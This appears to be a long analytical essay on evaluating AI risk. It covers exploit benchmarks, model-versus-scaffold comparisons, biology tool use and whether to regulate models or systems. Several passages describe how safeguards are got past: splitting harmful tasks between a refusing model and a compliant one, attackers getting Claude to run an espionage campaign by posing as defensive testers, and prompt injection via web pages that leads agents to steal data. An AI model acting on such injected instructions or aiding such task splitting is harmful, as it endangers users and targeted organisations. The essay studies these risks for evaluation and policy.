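*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about exploitation. It gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome, along with the official repair for each, so the models did not have to scan for or detect the flaws. Each model had three runs per flaw, with 300 turns per run. The table shows the number of flaws for which each model reached the top level, running code of its own choice.

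| | Plain scaffold | Plain scaffold with automatic reminders | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 16 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the seven others | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos adds 18 successes, while moving GPT-5.5 into Codex adds one. Most of the measured difference at this stage therefore comes from the model. But the comparison can't show whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model, because nobody ran Mythos in its developer's scaffold. Codex is also a general coding agent, and a scaffold built by exploitation specialists might add more.

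The scaffold matters more at lower levels of success. With the reminders to submit its work or keep going, GPT-5.5 built an intermediate attack tool for 22 flaws, up from 13 without the reminders. The reminders lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8.

Although the models had the same turn limit, a Mythos run with the plain scaffold cost $204 on average and a GPT-5.5 run cost $51. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the other models succeed, because those models' failed runs did not cluster at the turn limit.

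*ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark, reports a smaller gap, with 157 successes for Mythos and 120 for GPT-5.5. However, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, with some of the targets' defences switched off. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the 37 extra successes can't be attributed to either one alone.

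### Searching whole codebases

Carlini and colleagues report one test that is closer to a search. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run. At the two mildest levels, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos caused 595. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, while Opus took control of none. Mythos's advantage in finding crashes was therefore a little over twofold, much smaller than its advantage in exploiting them.

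The Firefox counts are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla, Firefox's developer, as saying that a scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes and a scan with an early version of Mythos led to 271. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 17 to 31 a month in 2025, according to Simon Willison's weblog.

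Mozilla had an expert scaffold as well as a strong model. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, the pipeline had the model write and run test cases to confirm its findings. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models. Nobody has published a scan of the same version of Firefox by Opus with the same pipeline and budget, so the rise from 22 to 271 can't be credited to the model alone.

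Spending may explain part of such increases. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners' searches. Epoch finds a clear jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, but is unsure how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It also suggests that Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit. If so, the stages are not independent, because skill at exploitation also improves triage.

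AISLE then ran its own search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws and reviews its own findings several times. Using GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, the scanner covered the whole FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. AISLE spent less than $100 in total that weekend, including on a scan of OpenBSD.

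Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real flaws, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. This is much better evidence than the first experiment provided, because nobody told the model where to look. Some doubt remains about how much the cheap model did, since AISLE used unnamed coding assistants for the final review.

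The scanner's success in finding the flaw in Anthropic's own FreeBSD example is weaker evidence because Fort gave the six models the right file. Five of them found the flaw in at least two of three runs. He argues that a full scan would give the same result because the scanner treats each file separately. That is true of detection, but in a full scan the finding would also have to rank among the 30 or 40 that someone reads.

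In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20b. With Gemma, 30 findings survived the review, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw Anthropic had found. GPT-OSS-20b detected that flaw but dropped it during triage.

Both models usually caught the flaw in repeated tests. False alarms were a more persistent problem, so clearbluejar added a stage that checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and kept the known flaw when clearbluejar supplied it separately. The model's weights stayed the same, so the reduction came from the scaffold. But clearbluejar designed the stage after reading those false alarms, so it may work less well on unfamiliar code.

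AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly credited flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD over one release cycle, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in an April release of the encryption software OpenSSL. These counts come from the projects' advisories, but they don't show how much effort each company put in. Fort also says AISLE can fine-tune its models for the work, so some of what he credits to the system may be due to the model.

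Tests of open-weight models do not settle the matter either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump Mythos made. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* found that, for one class of flaw, an open-weight model beat Mythos on accuracy and the number of flaws found. But Mythos ran in a security product that searches for many classes of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method.

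### Who benefits from each answer

The companies tend to attribute the decisive advantage to whatever they sell. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if customers think they are uniquely powerful. It may also have restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity for a wider release, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. AISLE and XBOW sell systems that can run on other companies' models. Semgrep has received early access to models from several AI developers and a cybersecurity grant from OpenAI. clearbluejar sells a course on building such scaffolds.

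The less commercial sources also have industry ties. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the scans. Brumley works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, a security company. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models for ExploitBench, though Lee and Brumley verified the results. Perhaps the most credible findings are those that go against the interests of the party reporting them, such as Fort's report of false alarms on repaired code and XBOW's conclusion that the new model was a major advance.

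### The missing experiment

To find out where the ability to search comes from, someone would have to give a strong and a weak model the same whole codebase, each with a plain and an expert scaffold. All four systems would need the same budget, and the evaluator would have to count false alarms as well as real flaws. The published evidence covers parts of this design:

| | Plain scaffold | Expert scaffold |
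|---|---|---|
| Strong model | Partly filled: Anthropic's searches with Mythos | Partly filled: Mozilla's search of Firefox |
| Weak model | Nearly empty: Semgrep supplied the file, and Anthropic's crash test supplied entry points to Opus 4.6, which is hardly a weak model | Partly filled: AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel |

AISLE's scanner fits better in the right-hand column because its prompts contain security expertise, although AISLE calls it deliberately simple. No two cells share the same codebase, budget and method of counting false alarms. The difference between any two results would therefore mix the effects of the model and the scaffold with those of everything else that changed.

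If AISLE is right about searching, the two systems with the expert scaffold should do about equally well, and both should beat the plain ones. If the model matters most, Mythos should win by a similar margin with either scaffold. If only Mythos with the expert scaffold finds the hardest flaws, the model and scaffold interact. The evaluator should repeat the comparison for exploitation, where Mythos already has a large lead on ExploitBench.

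Anthropic's budget for OpenBSD would pay for about 200 of AISLE's weekends, so a fair test might let the cheap model scan everything many times. But the budget must also cover the people who check the results. All of clearbluejar's model queries cost about $12. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs an hour per finding, checking Gemma's original 30 would cost $3,000, and checking the 5 left after the extra stage would cost $500.

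## Dangers found only in combinations

The two sides in the Mythos dispute disagreed about whether the model or the scaffold mattered more. Other researchers describe dangers that they don't attribute to any single part, because each part seems safe until it is combined with the others. Spera's theorem proves that such cases are possible. Showing that a particular danger is one of these cases requires testing each part separately and finding nothing dangerous in any of them.

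### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired strong language models with weak ones. The strong models, from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, refused harmful requests, while the weak ones, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, usually complied but often lacked the skill to do the job. All of these models are long out of date, but the study's design is still good.

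The idea is that many harmful tasks combine a hard part that is harmless by itself with an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the hard part to a strong model and the easy part to a weak one. The strong model never receives a harmful request, so it has nothing to refuse.

In the main test, the attacker wanted a useful program that contained a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program and the weak model altered it. GPT-4 judged whether each finished program worked and contained the flaw, across 300 tasks. Each model also did the whole job alone, once in a single step and once in the same two steps. Comparing the combination with a single model working in two steps separates the effect of adding a second model from the effect of dividing the work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

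| Weak model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Opus scored zero by itself, whether it did the task in one step or two. Splitting the task into two steps raised Llama 2 70B's score by about 1 percentage point, and adding Opus raised it by another 39. If a developer counted any score below 5% as safe, each model would pass on its own, even though the pair scored far above that threshold.

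Mixtral, by contrast, already succeeded on a quarter of the tasks alone, and the 6 points it gained from Opus could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of more than 2 points. Most of the danger in that pair was already present in Mixtral, the weak model. So whether the danger emerges from the combination depends on which weak model the attacker has.

An attacker would presumably use the best pair available. Without any Claude model, the study's best result is Mixtral's 25%. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, raises that to 42% when paired with Mistral 7B, and Opus raises it to 50%. Anthropic's release of Opus therefore added about 24 points if Haiku was unavailable, and about 8 points if Haiku was already available. Shapley values depend on the baseline in the same way.

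In the Llama–Opus pair, Opus very probably had the ability to do the harmful task alone, and only its trained refusals stopped it. Jones and colleagues checked why each model failed alone and found that the Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the open models nearly always answered but wrote poor code. Combining the models gets around Opus's refusals while leaving them intact. Jones and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals), because a model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the sound program.

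Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models individually is inadequate. That is true of tests that check only whether a model refuses. An evaluator who measured what Opus can do without its refusals would probably have found the ability without any second model. But the evaluator would also have to count harmless skills. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that is good only at summarising server logs, which could still help an attacker by preparing complicated material for a weaker model.

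In other tests, the weak model divided up the work itself. It thought of related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model then used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with Opus. The gain is smaller than the one for Llama 2 70B, but this method doesn't need a human who understands the job well enough to split it. Combining an image generator that refused to produce explicit images with a cruder one that didn't refuse gave a clearer result. On scenes in unrealistic settings, neither succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 30% of the time.

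The exact figures deserve some caution, because a language model judged the code and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts to jailbreak the strong models, and they accept that better jailbreaks might beat the combinations on some tasks. But neither problem could plausibly explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

They expected the problem to grow as models improve, since success rose with the quality of both models. The Mixtral result suggests a limit, because the attacker no longer needs the strong model once the weak one can do the whole job. AISI found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. This implies that pairing an open model with a closed one gives an attacker a head start of some months on tasks slightly too hard for the open models available at the time.

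Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, extend the argument to groups of models with no attacker. They cite market simulations in which separately aligned agents spontaneously settled on prices above the competitive level. Part of their definition of an emergent systemic risk is that evaluations of single models can't observe it. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave the experiments to later work. Single-model tests might still catch the pricing problem. An evaluator could put one agent in a simulated market with a scripted rival and see whether the agent follows the rival's price rises. If it does, each agent already had the tendency before interacting with the others.

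### Ordinary tools in the 2025 espionage campaign

An attacker can also hide the purpose of a job from a single model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

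The attackers relied mainly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and used hardly any malware of their own. They built their own framework to connect those programs to Claude and split each attack into technical tasks. Each copy of the model received only tasks that looked routine.

This resembles the letter-writing fraud, in which every part is also an ordinary product. But the judgement that no part was dangerous depends on what would replace a part if it were removed. The fair replacement for Claude here is a team of skilled human operators, which a state-sponsored group probably has. Those operators could have carried out dangerous attacks with the same scanners and password crackers, though more slowly. For this group, Claude seems mostly to have made the attacks cheaper and more numerous. A criminal with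 no such team might have needed Claude or a similar model to attack at all.

The figure of 80 to 90% measures Claude's share of the work, much like counting the bricks each man laid in Lewontin's wall. It doesn't measure Claude's share of the danger, because the campaign could not have gone ahead without humans choosing the targets and approving the most important steps. Finding out how much depended on Claude in particular would require running the same framework with a weaker model.

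### Three permissions and the theft of data

Permissions can be dangerous in combination even when nobody means them to cause harm. Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, open web pages and send messages. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send the user's private messages to a stranger. The scaffold puts the page into the prompt along with the user's request. The model has no reliable way to tell which instruction to follow, so it may follow both. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

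Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

| Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication | Exposed to this theft? | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Ordinary mistakes |
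| Yes | No | No | No | Mistakes about private matters |
| No | Yes | No | No | An attacker misleads the user |
| No | No | Yes | No | The agent sends something wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | An attacker distorts what the user learns about their own data |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The agent sends private data by mistake |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | An attacker acts through the agent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | All of the above |

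A system is exposed in only one row, and removing any one of the three conditions moves it out of that row. For any current model, these conditions therefore form a minimal unsafe set. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. He reports that the companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route data could leave by.

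The table is hard to apply because outside communication can take many forms. An agent that can load an image from a web address can send data as part of the address. A link that the agent shows its user can also send data if the user clicks on it. A developer may therefore mark the third column "No" by mistake for a system that belongs in the last row.

Counting tools doesn't help either, because one tool can meet all three conditions. Willison describes such a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed changes. Email access comes close, since a mailbox contains private messages and anyone can write to it. In these cases the danger comes from the combination of permissions within one tool, so a company that approved tools one at a time could catch it. The company would miss the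 same three permissions spread over three tools. Users often create that situation because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to mix tools from different sources.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned a similar list into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should be able to do no more than two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and communicate externally or change things. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a human or checked in some equally reliable way.

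Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers agents that change things without sending data out. Willison welcomed the rule but objected in November 2025 that one of the pairs it permits is still harmful, since an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public complaints and can edit a company's website might follow an instruction in a complaint to delete a page.

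Under Meta's wording, the website is arguably a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties and the rule already forbids it to work unsupervised. But on this reading the properties overlap, because any agent that can change something important also has access to something sensitive. A developer then cannot just count properties, and has to judge how much harm each change could do.

The difficulty is that the rule covers two harms with different minimum requirements. Stealing data requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send the data out, while sabotage requires only untrusted content and the ability to change something important. A rule that treats a system as unsafe only when three conditions are met can't describe both harms without stretching a definition.

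Limiting the rule to one session creates another gap. If an agent keeps notes, a hostile instruction that it saves today can take effect next week, when the agent has different permissions. HarnessSafe tests such delayed attacks. A developer would have to treat the agent's notes as untrusted whenever they might contain outside text.

### Is the model the root cause?

Willison himself traces the problem to one component. Language models follow instructions in whatever text they receive, and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. A model that could would be safe from this attack with all three permissions, so one could argue that the danger never came from the combination at all:

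1. With a model that reliably separated instructions from data, the three permissions together would not expose anyone to prompt injection.
2. Each permission is a normal and useful thing for an assistant to have.
3. So the danger comes from the model.

The premises are true, but they support the conclusion only if it means that the model is what we would most like to fix. The same model, just as easy to fool, couldn't be used for this theft if it had no private data and no way to send anything. By the but-for test, the model's weakness is a fourth necessary condition. As in Mackie's skin cancer example, which condition we call "the" cause depends on what we compare. We pick the weakness if we compare today's assistants with an ideal one, and the permissions if we compare them with each other.

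Calling the model the root cause is of limited use because no one can repair it. Companies sell filters meant to detect these attacks and often claim to catch 95% of them, which Willison regards as a failing grade in web security. If each new wording of an attack independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who tries 100 has a chance of over 99%. Removing a permission, by contrast, stays equally effective however many times the attacker tries.

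Willison also mentions designs that let a developer build a safer application around an unreliable model. If such a design works, the scaffold compensates for the model's weakness, much as the instructions in Codex compensated for GPT-6.2's omissions. These designs don't protect users who connect tools themselves, and Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three conditions.

### Language models with biology tools

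GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how biosecurity researchers used to sort AI risks into two groups. Language models "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge they could misuse, while specialist biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. An agent that can run the specialist models blurs this distinction, because it might let a novice use tools that previously required an expert. As evidence that agents can now run these models, GovAI cites *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a benchmark in which agents use them for protein design.

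If that happened, neither part alone would have been dangerous in a novice's hands, because the novice can't operate the specialist tool and the language model can't design as well without it. For an expert, the tool was already powerful, and the language model mainly saves time. The same combination therefore resembles the letter-writing system for a novice and the password system for an expert.

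Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested the early steps of such work for RAND, an American research organisation. They asked seven language models which biological tool to use. When a question named a function, such as designing a protein, many models scored at or near 80%. All seven did worse when the question described a project and left them to work out which function the project needed. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, since models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

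The same models then tried simple tasks with two real tools, one that predicts how viruses might evade immunity and one that designs proteins. They could do the tasks, but most could not do them every time, and success varied with the protein. Failures often came from working unsupervised and from mishandling data. Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help, and on one task many of them seemed to do worse with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added details were unrelated to the agents' mistakes. So at least on that task, difficulty operating software seems to have held the agents back, rather than a lack of biological knowledge.

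An ordinary benchmark score mixes those two abilities. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, tried to separate them with pairs of tasks that have identical scientific content. One task in each pair requires the model to write and run code and the other doesn't. Some models that were nearly perfect without code fell almost to the bottom when they needed it, and the ranking of models could change. These invented scores show how:

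| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% |

B is more dangerous than A when it is connected to a specialist tool and the user can't program, though an evaluator who only asks questions would worry more about A. A user who can program might still get more from A. "Biology capability" is therefore more than one quantity, and an evaluator can't measure it with a single test. The paper rightly calls its evidence preliminary, because it has only two matched pairs.

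It also reports that some models refused a task when they had a tool interface but answered the same question without the tools. Removing a tool in an ablation would then raise the score, and the evaluator might conclude that the tool made the system less capable when it had only triggered a safeguard. (Code tools could also be a real hindrance on tasks that mostly require reasoning.) Refusals were common in RAND's tests too, especially on tasks with viral proteins, so those scores probably understate what the closed models can do.

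*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) isolates the tools in another way, by keeping the language model fixed and comparing its answers to biology and chemistry exam questions with and without a scaffold that provides tools. The model is the right thing to hold constant, but exam questions can't test whether an agent can carry a design through many steps.

### Whose proteins are they?

Two laboratory experiments from 2026 give some idea of what the combination can do. Both concern *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes the first, in which Anthropic had its Claude models design binders using specialist tools that anyone can download. Claude decided which tools to install and run. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of the proteins, and 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success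 against 14 of 15 targets.

The specialist tools did the designing here, so Claude shouldn't be credited with everything a general-purpose model needs to invent a protein. Claude chose which tools to use and how. Measuring the value of those choices would require giving the same tools and targets to a fixed script and to a human expert. If the script also got 27%, Claude's contribution would be convenience, which could still matter a great deal to someone who couldn't have written the script.

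OpenAI gave its model a larger share of the work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives details of the laboratory tests. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences, which determine how a real protein folds, and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, including some for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, reported a binding rate of 19%.

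How much of the 10.9% belongs to GPT-6.2? The specialist models' choice of candidates makes this hard to say. Suppose only 2% of all the designs would have bound, and the selection kept 60% of the good designs but only 10% of the bad ones. The good designs that survive are then 1.2% of the original total and the bad ones are 9.8%, so

1.2 / (1.2 + 9.8) = 10.9%

of the selected designs bind. With these invented figures, most of the hit rate comes from the filter. With a weaker filter, GPT-6.2's own designs would have to be better to produce the same result. The comparison with RFdiffusion's 19% has a similar problem, since that figure comes from a separate experiment. A fair comparison would vary who makes the shape and who makes the sequence, while keeping the targets, the filter and the laboratory method the same.

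In OpenAI's second experiment, on sequences, the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. In a test with pieces of five medical antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound to their targets. Both rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the task is easier because it starts from proteins that already bind. The results suggest that the language model can take over some of the specialists' work on sequences, but not that it could have created the binders from scratch.

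The boundary between what a general model can do alone and what requires a specialist tool may be moving. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but OpenAI's latest internal model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody knows yet how well that result will carry over to the laboratory. If it does, this ability will have moved from a specialist tool into the weights of a general model, where step-by-step reasoning has already moved.

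A test of GPT-6.2 as a bare model, with no code or specialist tools, would miss most of this. OpenAI says the model designs by writing and running programs, so it needed a code interpreter even for the work that required no specialist model. An evaluator could remove the specialist models but keep the interpreter, to separate what a general coding agent can do from what the specialist models add.

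Even that test needs enough time, because an agent may be able to rebuild a tool that has been removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model, released in June 2026, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, evaluated it with OpenAI's content filters switched off, so their refusals could not hide the ability. *ReproBAIT* (2026) measures this ability with a benchmark in which agents write and train the specialist tools themselves. If an agent can rebuild a missing tool, the tool is a reachable capability in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, and removing it or restricting access to it may only delay the agent.

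The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concentrates on tools that materially help with design, especially when agents use them, rather than the many that only classify or check things. That is a reasonable way to decide which combinations to test first. But someone still has to make the designed protein, and in the laboratory trial that Musheno describes, models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete the practical work. Professionals did that work in both protein experiments, so a high success rate in them measures what a model and its tools achieve with a skilled laboratory, which a novice does not have.

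## Should the model or the whole system be judged?

In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-6.2 designed proteins with the help of a code interpreter, specialist biological models and a professional laboratory. A regulator worried about such work could judge the model by what it would let anyone with the other parts do, or judge each complete system where someone uses it. The first approach puts the burden on the few companies that train the most advanced models, while the second puts it on everyone who builds or runs a system.

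### The case for judging the model

The argument has three premises:

1. The model is the scarce and costly part of a dangerous system.
2. Scaffolds and tools are cheap and spread quickly.
3. Anyone who has the model can add them.
4. So any danger that a plausible addition would unlock should count against the model.

Davidson and colleagues support premises 1 and 2. In 2023 only a handful of organisations could afford to train a frontier model, while improving a finished one was cheap. But they also concluded that, because so many people can improve a model cheaply, regulators can't concentrate only on those with vast computing resources.

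Premise 1 is doubtful for some dangers, because expertise, materials or a specialist tool may be scarcer than the model. Musheno's report for CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used genomic models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Which of these is scarce depends on the attacker, since a well-equipped laboratory might lack only the model, while a novice with the same model would lack almost everything else.

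The best models may also be scarce only briefly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

Premise 2 holds better for an email account or a web search than for a scaffold built by specialists. Some parties to the Mythos dispute regard such a scaffold as the decisive part of the system. The premise also fails for a tool that runs only on its owner's servers, because the owner can refuse customers.

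Premise 3 is plainly true of someone who has the weights, but less clearly true of a customer who sends queries to the developer's servers. A company that hosts a model decides which tools to run for its customers, and it can monitor queries and close accounts. But a customer can still run a scaffold on their own computer and send the company only text, so a hosting company can see much of what customers attach but can't fully control it. Hosting also gives no protection once someone steals the weights, and Sharkey and colleagues expect thieves to target the most expensive and capable systems.

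Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can go wrong, because a weaker model with the same additions may do as well. In the password system, the strong model finds 80 passwords and the much weaker one finds 78. Counting all 80 against the strong model would justify withholding it, and that would protect the owners of two accounts. The sensible amendment is to count only what the model adds:

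marginal danger = best result attackers could get with the new model − best result they can already get without it

For the passwords this is 2 in 100. For the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, where Mythos had a large lead, it is much larger.

A purely marginal rule, which judges each release only by the risk it adds, can let risk build up over several releases. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that raises attackers' success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and five companies in turn each release a model that raises it by 8. Every release passes, but the success rate rises by 40 points in total. The regulator can avoid this by comparing each release with the success rate on a fixed date, or by also setting an absolute limit.

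The word "plausible" in the conclusion also needs a standard, since any model would look dangerous if paired with a program that did the whole job by itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* explains the standard car makers already use, which requires them to allow for failures from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even abuse that the law or the contract forbids. By analogy, a developer would answer for additions it could reasonably foresee, whether or not its terms of service permit them. Those would clearly include a shell and a web browser, but probably not a secret tool that only one intelligence agency has.

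### The case for judging the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argued the opposite in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails, which would also block ordinary marketing emails.

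They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. A propagandist could have an honest model summarise real news stories accurately, then add the misleading context afterwards. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

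These examples show that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, and so can't prevent misuse by itself. Evaluators may still be able to judge how dangerous it would be to release the model, because they only need to estimate how much more attackers in general could do with it, not what a particular user intends.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend assessing the marginal risk of releasing a model. In work with others, they found this risk to be low for open models that detect software vulnerabilities and substantial for those that make sexual images of people without their consent. The finding on vulnerabilities dates from 2024, long before Mythos. They also want testers to find out whether AI can automate a whole attack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders get early warning. Such a test measures a model with strong additions.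 Their disagreement with the other side is therefore narrower than their essay's title suggests, and is mostly about where to put the defences. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some defences belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about incentives is harder to answer. A developer that builds the best possible attack scaffold may discover that criminals could use its model for hacking and that it cannot stop them. It would then have to release the model knowing this, so it has an incentive not to look. If evaluators should judge a model with its strongest plausible additions, someone other than the developer should probably build those additions.

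The case for judging the whole system is strongest for accidents and attacks on honest users. In Willison's trifecta, an assistant's exposure to data theft depends on its permissions. A test of the bare model could measure how easily hostile text misleads it, but couldn't show which permissions a particular company had switched on.

### Too many systems to test

Defenders of model-level judgement reply that nobody could test every deployment. Someone choosing among five models, three scaffolds and ten optional tools can build 5 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 15,360 different systems, not counting differences in prompts. By contrast, the chairs who drafted the European Union's safety rules for the most advanced models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. AISI also had to be selective, and in its first year it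 concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capability.

System-level rules are possible despite the number of combinations, because one rule can cover a whole class of systems. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, applies to any agent with a certain set of permissions, so it can be used without testing 15,360 agents. But whoever writes such a rule has to know in advance which features make a system dangerous.

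A stronger argument against judging only the whole system seems to be that system-level rules work only on people who are willing to follow them. A bank that connects an assistant to its customers' accounts can submit the finished system for inspection, and has good reason to. A fraudster who builds a system to write scam letters won't. Stopping the fraudster requires acting earlier, on a part that an honest company supplies, or later, where the letters arrive. What to judge therefore depends on who puts the system together. An honest organisation can provide the complete system, which tells an inspector more than the parts do, but when the builder is an attacker, the inspector can only examine the parts and work out what the attacker could make of them.

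### The main cause and the best place to intervene

Even when an evaluation shows which component contributes most to a danger, it may be better to restrict a different one. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a flood control system that cost $14.5 billion. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper argues that weakened public services and other deteriorating infrastructure also helped cause nearly 1,400 deaths, and that the focus on the levee narrowed people's view of what to repair. Conversely, a component that explains little of the difference between two systems may be the easiest one to take away from an attacker.

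Three questions help in choosing which part of the system to restrict: how much attackers need it, how easily they could replace it, and how many of them the restriction would reach. Suppose attackers with a competent laboratory try to design and make a harmful protein using an advanced model hosted on its developer's servers, a specialist design tool that anyone can download, and a company that makes DNA to order. With all three, 40 of 100 attempts succeed. These figures are invented.

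| | Successes if the part is missing | Successes with the best substitute | Share of attackers a restriction reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | 2 | 36 | 5% |
| Advanced model | 10 | 12 | 30% |
| DNA supplier | 5 | 25 | 90% |

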